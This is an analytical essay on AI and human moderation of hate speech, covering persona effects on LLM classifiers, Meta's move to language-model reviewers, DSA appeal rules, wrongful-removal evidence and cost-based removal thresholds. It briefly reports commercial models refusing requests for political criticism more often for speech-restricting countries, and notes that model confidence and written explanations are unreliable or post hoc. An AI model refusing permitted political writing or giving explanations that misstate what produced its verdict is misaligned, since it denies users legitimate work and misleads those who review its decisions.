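The friendly sentences directly test for false alarms. Most systems gave them average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03 or less. Scores for "alt-right members" ranged from 0.957 on Mistral's service to 0.000 on GPT-4o. A platform might well want to remove praise of the Klan under its rule on dangerous organisations, but a system that reacts to the name alone could also flag a march organiser's warning that the Klan is coming.

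All the sentences were in English and came from templates, and the general models are now several generations old. The newest model tested on real tweets in several languages was GPT-5.1, which flagged many tweets that were not hateful in the 2026 study by Tonneau's team.

### Political personas

Disagreement between models matters more if it follows political lines. Researchers can test for this by giving a model a persona, a short description of the person it should answer as, and checking whether its verdicts change.

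Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models each answer a 62-question political test as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they picked sets of 400 personas with extreme results and had the model classify the same posts while playing each of those personas.

On 10,000 general posts, the personas changed the accuracy of the three text models by at most 1.3 percentage points, but they changed the mix of errors more. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, caught 74% of the hateful posts with right-wing authoritarian personas and 84% with left-wing libertarian ones. The published figures imply that its false-positive rate also rose, from about 20% to 24%. Accuracy alone would not show this shift, since it was 79% with the right-wing authoritarian personas and 78% with the left-wing libertarian ones.

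The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The table gives the share that Llama 3.1 70B classified as hate speech.

| Target of the posts | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% |

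The model flagged more of the attacks on a political side when its persona belonged to that side than when its persona belonged to the opposing one. Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model, did the same. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged more attacks on every group when it had a left-wing persona.

The dataset's annotators had labelled all 688 posts hateful, so Civelli and colleagues treat every unflagged post as missed hate. But the hate-speech rules of Meta, YouTube and X do not protect political allegiance. Under those rules, flagging a post was a false positive unless it also attacked people for their race, religion or another protected characteristic. On that reading, Llama 3.1 70B wrongly flagged between two-fifths and three-quarters of the attacks, and the persona determined which side's critics were wrongly flagged more often.

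Platforms are unlikely to give a moderation model the persona of a far-left activist. The experiment also did not test the models on the political posts without personas, so it cannot show which way the models lean by default. It does show that a few words in the prompt, unrelated to the policy, can shift the verdicts on political posts by up to 20 points.

*The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, however, found no correlation between a persona's politics and a model's verdicts on hateful memes. That experiment used only one model, and the memes were not chosen for attacks on political groups, where the later study found the largest differences. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that models with more safety training were less influenced by personas than "uncensored" ones, and more accurate (69.0%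 against 64.1%). A platform using a mainstream commercial model may therefore face a smaller problem than results from these open models suggest.

*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that even personas with no political content changed the verdicts when four models classified posts as each of 16 personality types. More strikingly, on the 2017 tweets from Davidson's team, nearly all the models contradicted the human labels more than 70% of the time for most personas. About three-quarters of those tweets are offensive but not hateful, so a model that treated all offensive language as hate, a long-standing mistake in the field, would produce a mismatch of roughly that size. The paper's figures alone cannot confirm that this is what happened.

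Models show a different slant in what they will write. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) studied ten commercial models. They refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning countries that restrict speech, against 14% for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026). When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to support the permissive governments, so the refusals do not seem to reflect a bias toward governments that restrict speech. The study did not test whether a model that refuses to write "Down with the president" would leave the slogan up when someone else posts it.

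### Should a better model replace human reviewers?

Suppose a platform finds that its model makes fewer mistakes than its human reviewers. One argument for replacing them runs as follows:

1. On average, the model makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers.
2. A platform should give each decision to whoever makes fewer mistakes on average.
3. So the platform should give every decision to the model.

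The average result can be good even when the result on a small category is bad. In the invented figures below, one post in a hundred is about a protest.

| | Wrong on 990,000 ordinary posts | Wrong on 10,000 protest posts | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 6% | 10% | 60,400 |
| Model | 4% | 20% | 41,600 |

The model makes almost a third fewer errors overall but twice as many on protest posts. Real models might do better on protest posts than people, who got all eight reviews wrong in the Cuban, wampum belt and Argentine cases. But that is a separate claim, and the first premise provides no evidence for it. If the real figures did resemble those in the table, it would be sensible to give the model the ordinary posts and have people review the rest.

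A language model is also likely to repeat the same mistake across many posts. Suppose 10,000 people post a new slogan that breaks no rule. If each human reviewer has a 20% chance of misreading it, independently of the others, about 2,000 posts are removed and the slogan still circulates. If there is a 20% chance that the model misreads it, the expected number of removals is the same, but the model will probably remove either all the posts or none, so the slogan could disappear overnight. Appeals would help less, too. A second human reviewer would restore about 1,600 of the 2,000 posts, while running the same model again with the same prompt would restore few or none.

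ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report from a European centre for civil-society law, warns that language models learn from biased data and can amplify the bias at scale. ECNL adds that most platforms use ready-made models, so a few companies' models shape public debate in many places, and that these models' training data often contains little protest or dissident speech. The results from Fasching and Lelkes partly ease this concern, because they indicate that platforms using different models would not all make the same mistakes. However, they also add to it, because how a post is treated would depend on which company's model the platform used.

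A uniform error is easier to fix, which is the best reply to the objection about repetition. Adding one sentence about the slogan to the policy could restore all 10,000 posts, whereas no single change would fix 2,000 scattered human mistakes. People who work from one rulebook can also all make the same mistake, as Meta's moderators did with "marg bar". But someone has to notice the error first, so people have to read a sample of the model's decisions and some of the appeals.

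Defenders of the argument can also point out that human reviewers are a poor standard. They tire and disagree with one another, and Meta's do not record their reasons, whereas a model can give a reason for every decision. Participants in experiments described in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* rated models below human moderators, but models that explained their decisions and talked users through the policy could increase trust.

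These points count against relying on a single tired reviewer, not against human review in general. Disagreement between reviewers is useful because it shows which posts need a closer look. A model's written explanation is less useful than it seems. Girón and colleagues note that most such explanations are post hoc, meaning they justify a verdict without showing what produced it. ECNL also notes that a company can train human reviewers and hold them accountable.

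Average error is the right basis for choosing a single judge for every post, but a platform can divide posts between a language model and human reviewers. The model's own confidence is a poor basis for dividing them. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that models were systematically overconfident and that their stated certainty was unreliable, so a platform that let a model decide whenever it was confident would wrongly remove many posts.

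Comparing several verdicts may work better. In the experiment by Civelli and colleagues, verdicts from Llama 3.1 70B under opposing personas agreed with a kappa of 0.84 on general posts and only 0.41 on political ones. This suggests a platform could find contested political posts by running two or three different models and sending the posts they disagree on to reviewers. This would cost more per post, and an error shared by all the models would still get through. It also requires reviewers, and Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a Guardian report from November in which one Meta employee describes moderation there as running with "skeleton teams".

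### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use language models to moderate posts. In its announcement, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board promises a report with guidance for the whole industry. Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its new enforcement system.

The Board sees real advantages in the technology. It lists fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, wider coverage, less harm to the people who read abusive posts, and better moderation in languages with little training data. Its list of risks includes bias, invented facts, sarcasm, coded language and failures during crises. It asked the public for evidence on six matters:

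- how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers
- how to design large systems, including when to send a post to a person
- how to use context without introducing bias or invented facts
- how models perform in under-resourced languages and on images, audio and video
- how to tell users about automated decisions and let them appeal
- how to test and audit the systems

In its earlier response to Meta's plans, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board worried about models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms". It called for regular audits of actual performance and for independent oversight, whether people or machines do the moderating.

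CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, sent the inquiry a submission mainly about hate that models might miss. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The text on the video reads "- 6 million" followed by a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also wants platforms to enforce their rules in usernames, comments and audio, and to treat accounts with large followings like any others.

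Free-expression advocates fear the opposite error, that automated moderation will remove too much. In July, before the inquiry opened, York and McSherry (2026) argued for stronger accountability in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. EFF cites the principle that companies should automate removals only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". It also quotes a 2025 joint declaration by free-expression experts from the UN and three regional bodies, who warned that AI moderation "can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship".

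Both sides want models to use more context, which would help both up to a point. The Hitler video leaves no doubt about what the juice box means. But an instruction to look for hidden meanings in harmless symbols would also apply to the watermelon, which many people post in support of Palestinians. When the rest of the post gives no clue, the platform has to choose a default, as the Board's majority and minority found with "From the river to the sea". A more capable model would not settle that choice, because the two sides disagree about which mistake is worse.

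EFF's principle doesn't specify which posts a company should measure accuracy on. With its access to Meta's system, the Board could ask for separate error rates for protest posts in each language. Its own past cases would make a poor test set because the rulings have been public for years, and a model that restored the wampum belt post might have learned the answer from the ruling. A fair test would need recent posts that nobody has written about, judged by people who know the country and the protest.

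## How platforms act on the flags

When a hate-speech flag is wrong, the harm to the author depends on whether the platform deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer.

### From flag to penalty

A hypothetical platform uses two thresholds. Its system automatically deletes any post that scores 0.95 or more. Posts between 0.60 and 0.95 go into a review queue, and the system shows them to fewer people in the meantime. In the earlier invented example, the post by the parent who quoted the racist at the march scored 0.69, so it joins the queue. A reviewer reaches it four days later and clears it. The platform records a correct decision, but the marches lasted a week and most of the people who would have read the post never saw it.

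Reducing a flagged post's reach appeals to platforms because it limits the spread of hateful posts without deleting harmless ones flagged by mistake. Users are least likely to notice this penalty, and they call it shadow-banning when the platform doesn't tell them about it. X has used it openly since April 2023, when it began labeling some posts as possible violations of its hateful-conduct rule and keeping them out of search results and recommendations.

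A removal often counts against the account as well. Companies call this a strike, and their published rules set out what repeated strikes lead to:

| Platform | Penalties for repeated violations | When a strike expires |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, under rules from 2023 | Limits on some features from the second strike, a one-day posting ban at the seventh, 30 days at the tenth | After a year |
| YouTube | A warning, then upload bans of one and two weeks; a third strike within 90 days ends the channel | After 90 days |
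| TikTok | A permanent ban when strikes reach a limit, which is lower for more harmful violations | After 90 days |

Under a strike system, the risk of losing an account can rise much faster than the rate of wrongful removals. Suppose a YouTube channel posts ten videos in 90 days, each quoting hate in order to condemn it, and the owner never appeals or takes the training course that can clear a warning. YouTube would end the channel after wrongly removing four videos, one for the warning and three for the strikes. If each video has a 10% chance of wrongful removal, independently of the others, the chance of losing the channel is 1.3%. If the chance per video is 30%, the chance of losing the channel is 35%. Tripling the error rate therefore makes losing the channel 27 times as likely. Activists who document abuse have more to lose from a mediocre classifier than its error rate suggests.

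### Reasons and appeals in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users in the European Union the right to know why a platform acted against them. It leaves platforms free to write their own rules on lawful speech, but according to the text from the Council of the EU, they must apply those rules with "due regard" to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

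Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it deletes or demotes a post or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools, and explain how to challenge the decision. If the system demoted the parent's post, the platform should tell the parent which rule the post supposedly broke and whether a classifier flagged it.

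In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied the duty to explain demotion in a political case. It ruled that X had broken the DSA by restricting the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without properly telling him why. Mekić had shared a news article about the European Commission's campaign for a law against child abuse material.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a decision. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* quotes the requirement that platforms handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Meta's systems closed the appeal over the Iranian cartoon without anyone reading it, which the Act would forbid for a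 user in the EU. A user who loses can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that people appealing moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram could not say why they disagreed or supply evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has since agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made these commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

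A text box where users can explain a flagged post could do a lot to protect counter-speech, but only if somebody reads the explanation. A parent could write "I was quoting the man who shouted this at my son" and attach a photograph of the march, giving reviewers context they often lack.

Meta has also promised that people will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. This will make it easier for people to report real hate, but also for a movement's opponents to report its posts in bulk. Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. That would deter a prankster more than it would deter hundreds of people who each report one slogan they sincerely think is hateful.

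### What an appeal rate can measure

Article 15 of the DSA also requires platforms to publish the number of complaints, the number of decisions reversed, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. It does not specify how to calculate the error rate.

The rate at which a platform reverses removals on appeal is a poor substitute for its error rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 300 of the removals. It could report that it reversed 30% of the removals that users appealed, or 3% of all removals. Neither figure measures the share of removals that were wrong, because many people with a good case never appeal, and the reviewers who hear appeals also make mistakes, as they did in the wampum belt case. To estimate the error rate, the platform would have to draw a random sample of removals and have well-informed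 people judge them again.

Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by language, but only for the official languages of the member states, which do not include Arabic, Farsi or Hebrew. A Palestinian or Iranian exile in Berlin has the same right to appeal as any German, but the platform does not have to publish how often its tools misclassify posts in Arabic or Farsi.

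### Meta stops looking for most hate speech

Meta used to search for hate speech with classifiers and act on much of it before anyone reported it. On 7 January 2025, the day it rewrote its hate-speech policy, Meta announced that it would keep searching for illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but would generally wait for a user report before acting on less severe violations. It also said it would require more confidence before removing posts and would end most demotions.

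Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, justified the change with an estimate that one or two of every ten enforcement actions the company took in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The estimate covered all of Meta's rules, not just those on hate speech.

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the share of violating content that users saw barely changed for most problem areas. In the same quarter, it acted on 3.4 million Facebook posts for hateful conduct, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

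A company can halve its mistaken removals by removing half as many posts, even if its judgment does not improve. If it used to remove 1,000 posts and got 150 wrong, removing 500 at the same error rate would cut the mistakes to 75. Meta did not disclose how it calculated the drop in mistakes, according to the news agency UNB, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from better decisions and how much from fewer removals. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, argues that the quarter's figures probably do not reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms, because the new policy changed how the company assesses and reports violations such as hate speech.

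The change also affected whose protest posts get reviewed. A classifier that scans every post picks out those whose words resemble its training examples, whereas a system that relies on reports picks out posts that have annoyed somebody, and a prominent movement has plenty of opponents willing to report its posts. The watermelon image drew 937 reports without breaking any rule. But a counter-speech post read only by sympathetic friends is safer than before, because none of them is likely to report it.

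### From reviewers to language models

Meta's second change was to who judges flagged posts. In May 2025 the company wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and rely less on outside companies for moderation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), those companies include Accenture, whose staff have reviewed posts for Meta.

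In tests described in the announcement, the new systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the results concerned hate speech. Solicitation is easier to identify than hate speech in one respect, because an advertisement for sex has much the same purpose whoever posts it.

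Meta also said that the systems could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and adapt to slang and code words. It promised that people would keep making the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Its examples did not include appeals against the removal of a single post, which is how most disputes over protest speech begin.

Meta moved from human reviewers to language models faster than "over the next few years" might suggest. In *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, Wallace (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% share to 2025. If that is right,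 the replacement was well under way before the public announcement.

Half of review requests is less than half of all moderation, because older classifiers were already removing many posts without sending them for review. But the new models have taken over the cases that Meta used to consider worth a reviewer's time, where counter-speech and political insults had the best chance of being left up.

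TikTok said in 2025 that automated systems had found and removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. This is a share of removals, so it isn't directly comparable with Meta's figure, which is a share of review requests.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence for the new models is its statement to the Guardian that on average they make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and find 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

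An example shows what such figures could mean. Say human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 850 of them rightly and 150 wrongly, which is in the middle of the range that Kaplan gave for all of Meta's enforcement. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 935 posts rightly. The wrongful removals depend on how Meta counts:

- If the model makes 13% fewer wrong removals in total, it makes about 130.
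- If the share of its removals that are wrong is 13% lower, that share drops from 15% to 13%. The model makes about 140 wrong removals, because it removes more posts overall.

Either result would be a modest improvement, with roughly one removal in eight still wrong. The total number of mistakes could also rise, because a model is cheaper than a person and a company may use it to review many more posts. Twice as many reviews at a slightly lower error rate would produce more mistakes.

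Meta's two percentages can't be properly interpreted because the company hasn't said what error rates they start from, which rules and languages it tested, or who decided which answers were right. According to The Decoder, Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. Some of those decisions were wrong in the ways described earlier. If they also served as the correct answers in the test, a model could score well by repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

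Employees told the Guardian that the models have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Some teams have half the staff they once had. One employee said that even a user who knows somebody at Meta now finds it very difficult to reach a person who can help, "especially if it's a highly nuanced case". In the Financial Times report, an insider complained that the models still removed or shadow-banned harmless content, and that such a fast change had too little oversight.

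These accounts come from anonymous staff, some of whom may fear for their jobs, and include no error rates, so they are weak evidence that the models make more mistakes than reviewers did. They are better evidence about what happens after a mistake, because employees know whether the team that used to fix such cases still exists. Decisions could now be more accurate on average, as Meta says, while protest groups wait longer to get wrongly removed posts back, as its employees say.

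When the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home in spring 2020, YouTube let automated systems remove more videos without human review. It reported removing about 11.4 million videos between April and June, almost twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users appealed about 325,000 of the removals, and YouTube reversed roughly half of those, up from a quarter of appeals between January and March. It brought back more human review that autumn.

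YouTube had knowingly accepted more wrongful removals to catch more harmful videos, and its classifiers were far cruder than today's language models, so the episode is weak evidence of how accurate Meta's models are. It is useful because YouTube published figures for removals, appeals and reversals over the same period, which let outsiders see the drawbacks of the change. Comparable figures from Meta for hateful conduct, before and after it switched to the models, would be more informative than the 13%.

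Other companies are not much more open about their current systems. In an October 2026 report cited by Wallace, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. The institute called relying on such systems as the main form of oversight during an election "an untested proposition".

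### Evidence of wrongful removals

Researchers don't have access to a random sample of removals, so they have estimated the problem in other ways. The most informative study, published by the consultancy BSR in September 2022, reviewed how Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Meta commissioned it after a recommendation from the Oversight Board. BSR examined Meta's internal data and documents and interviewed employees and affected users.

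BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content, relative to the number of users, and had left up more violating content in Hebrew. It found no intentional bias, but it identified several causes of the difference:

- Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its systems detected far more potential violations in Arabic.
- Meta may have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect.
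- Somebody working for a contractor put #AlAqsa, the name of the mosque in Jerusalem where police and Palestinians had clashed, on a list of blocked hashtags. The name resembled an entry on a US government sanctions list, for the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades.
- Users whose posts Meta wrongly removed also collected strikes, which then reduced the visibility of their other posts.

Although Meta paid for it, BSR's review is stronger evidence than user complaints because BSR could examine posts and error data that outsiders never see. Its main weakness is that it published the direction of the difference without the error rates. The Hebrew finding also points to a source of bias besides inaccuracy. A platform with two equally good classifiers could still treat two communities unequally by running only one of them.

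For *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), Human Rights Watch asked people on social media, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to send in examples of suppressed posts about Israel and Palestine. It reviewed 1,050 cases from October and November 2023, covering more than 60 countries. In 1,049 of them the content was peaceful and supported Palestinians, and in one it supported Israel. In over 300 cases the user could not appeal because the appeal system did not work.

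The ratio of 1,049 to 1 cannot be the ratio of wrongful removals, because people who follow Human Rights Watch, or who had already heard complaints of anti-Palestinian censorship, were more likely to respond. The organisation warned that its cases might not reflect the overall distribution. The cases do show that the problem was widespread. They also include restrictions that a study of deleted posts would miss, such as users suddenly being unable to comment or follow an account. Meta made many of the removals under its rule on dangerous organisations, so the total is not a count of hate-speech errors.

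In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Oliver Haimson and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users about whether platforms had removed their posts or accounts, and what the removed material was. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other users.

Conservatives' posts included misinformation and hate speech, and the researchers concluded that platforms had often removed their posts in line with the rules. Black participants often described posts about racism or racial justice. Transgender participants described posts about queer issues, criticism of dominant groups such as men or white people, and material that platforms had treated as sexual although it followed the guidelines.

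The survey is useful because it asked people at both ends of the political spectrum the same questions, and it suggests that groups with the same number of removals can have different numbers of mistaken ones. However, the researchers had to classify many posts from users' own descriptions, and some people forget what they wrote or make it sound milder. "Criticism of white people" also covers both a complaint about privilege and a sentence like "White people are terrorists", which Meta's rule would ban.

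Another often-cited figure comes from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. According to EFF, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This more likely means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since Facebook plainly did not delete about three-quarters of all peaceful Arabic posts. The system's precision would then be 23%, which is plausible when violating posts are rare. The figure also concerns terrorism detection, although people sometimes cite it in arguments about hate speech.

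Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks the censorship of information about reproductive health, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 18 to about 110.

The timing of the increase fits the arrival of the new models, but reported cases also increase when more people hear about the group collecting them. The total does not separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones, or hate-speech enforcement from enforcement of other rules. An increase this large deserves an investigation, and Meta could investigate by checking which systems closed those 657 accounts.

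### The suspension of No Kings

An incident in October 2026 showed the importance of that last step. No Kings, a coalition that has organised mass protests against President Donald Trump since 2025, held a national day of action on 17 October to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, while events were under way around the country, its Instagram account went offline. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m.

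Meta's spokesman Andy Stone apologised just after 6 p.m. He said that posting, sharing or commenting "at very high frequencies" can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings by mistake. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

The next day Stone gave a different explanation, saying that Meta's network security systems had detected somebody using a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags. The volume of requests had risen about fourfold in bursts on 17 October. In a longer quotation in Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), Stone said the requests resembled "automated bot traffic rather than an ordinary human browsing".

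The coalition's objection is a good argument against Stone's first explanation but not his second, because an account can read thousands of posts while publishing very few. The second explanation is also more specific, and Meta's server logs could confirm or refute it. But it came from the same spokesman who had been wrong, or at least misleading, a day earlier. The coalition also said it had received reports that other people's posts about No Kings and early voting were inaccessible or restricted, which a security system reacting to one account's traffic would not explain.

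Neither explanation involves hate-speech detection. Someone who saw only the outcome could easily have assumed otherwise, because the account belonged to an angry political movement, an automated system took it down, and Meta called the removal an error. Listing the case among activist posts that classifiers mistook for hate would be inaccurate and would point Meta towards the wrong repair, since new hate-speech training labels cannot fix a system that counts page requests.

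Four causes could produce the same blank page, and each would leave different evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A hate-speech classifier | A violation notice that names a post and the hateful-conduct rule | Better labels, a higher threshold or human review |
| A wave of user reports | Many reports shortly before the suspension | Checks for coordinated reporting |
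| A security system | Records of unusual posting or automated reading | A warning or a slower connection before suspension |
| Political interference | Internal messages or requests from officials | Public disclosure or a court order |

Legum raises the last possibility and lists other restrictions on Trump's critics that Meta called errors. In September, for example, Instagram suspended the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and Meta said it had disabled them by mistake. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings, and Meta did not answer. The pattern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that Meta treats Trump's supporters better, because the list includes only his critics. Meta's failure to answer is not evidence of interference either.

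An outside body can press a platform for an answer, as Brazil's electoral court did the same month. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts in favour of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and Meta blamed technical errors. The court found Meta's first response insufficient and gave it 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate, as Wallace reports. Prosecutors later argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign also said that Meta had treated it unfairly.

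The No Kings organisers had no comparable way to make Meta produce its records on the day of the protest. Article 17 would have required Meta to give a user in the EU its reasons for the suspension by the time it took effect, including whether an automated system had made the decision. The organisers, who were in the United States, had to piece the reasons together from a spokesman's posts on X.

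## Weighing wrongful removals against missed hate

Any threshold lets some hate through and takes some harmless posts down. Choosing one therefore means deciding how bad each mistake is.

### The threshold as a ratio of costs

Let C_FP be the harm done by wrongly removing a harmless post and C_FN the harm done by leaving a hateful one up. For a post that is hateful with probability p, removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is the better choice when the second cost is larger, which works out as

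p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general formula for the threshold that also allows for harm from correct decisions. If only mistakes do harm and both kinds are equally bad, a post should be removed when its probability of being hateful is above 0.5. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a missed hateful post, the threshold is 0.75. Only the ratio matters in these cases, so nobody has to measure the harm of either mistake on its own.

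The ratio between the two harms can differ from post to post. If missing a call to attack a mosque is five times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless post, the threshold for removing a possible call is a probability of 1/6, so the platform should remove some posts that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

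Christopher, in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, quotes a Berkeley doctoral student, Olivier Boutin, who asks whether it is better to catch 95% of hate speech and wrongly flag 1% of other posts, or to catch 99% and wrongly flag 5%. Boutin says there is no right answer, but the base rate determines how much worse a miss must be than a wrongful removal to justify the stricter option. If 1% of 100,000 posts are hateful, the stricter option catches 40 more hateful posts and takes down 3,960 more harmless ones, so it is worth choosing only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad. At the 12% base rate of the climate test set, a miss would have to be about seven times as bad.

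Few researchers have tried to measure how much harm wrongful removals and missed hate each do. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 160 regular social media users about how a fictional platform handled 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Half the participants rated their agreement on a scale with no upper limit, which let them record one decision as twice as bad as another. Participants objected more strongly when the platform acted against a harmless post than when it missed a hateful one, which supports a threshold above 0.5. But they were onlookers, and the researchers excluded replies and tweets that mentioned another user, though a lot of abuse reaches its targets that way. People who receive that abuse might weigh the two errors differently.

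### Scores that match real frequencies

The rule only works if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 are hateful. Lammerts and colleagues warn that neural networks can be confident and wrong, and they rescaled their models' scores before applying a threshold. Even so, the best thresholds were much higher on tweets from an unfamiliar source than on tweets like the training data, and posts about a new protest also come from an unfamiliar source.

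A change in the base rate is enough to spoil the scores. Elkan shows how to correct for it, most simply with odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

The invented supporter's post scored 0.81, which means odds of 4.26 to 1 that it is hateful. If that score was accurate where 12% of posts are hateful, but the platform now applies it where only 1% are, the odds fall to 0.32 to 1 and the probability to 0.24. A platform that used the raw score with a threshold of 0.75 would remove the post, even though it is about three times as likely to be harmless as hateful.

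The correction assumes that hateful and harmless posts each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. That is doubtful once a movement has coined new slogans. A safer check is to have people label a few hundred fresh posts from the protest, group them by score, and count how many in each group are hateful.

An F1 score at one threshold cannot reveal bad calibration. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) found in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that research at major machine-learning conferences relies mostly on single-threshold measures. They recommend measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless). If the supporter's post is harmless, a score of 0.81 gives a squared gap of 0.66, while a score of 0.24 gives 0.06.

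### Raising the threshold for a march

The case for a higher threshold during a protest is that wrongful removals do more damage then. A post saying where a march starts is useless once the march is over, even if an appeal restores it. If a wrongful removal is as bad as a missed hateful post in a normal week but three times as bad in the week of the march, the threshold should rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

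The errors may also fall mainly on one side of the dispute because of dialect, slogans or one-sided training data, which would change who gets heard. A higher threshold only partly helps. If it cuts the two sides' false-positive rates from 4% and 2% to 1% and 0.5%, far fewer people lose posts, but one side still loses them at twice the other's rate.

But hate can also surge during protests. *Offline events and online hate* identifies a spike in hate posts around the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed. The researchers read random samples of 500 hate posts from around each spike to work out what had caused it. After the assassination of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, religious hate, most of it Islamophobic, rose 90% above the previous week's level.

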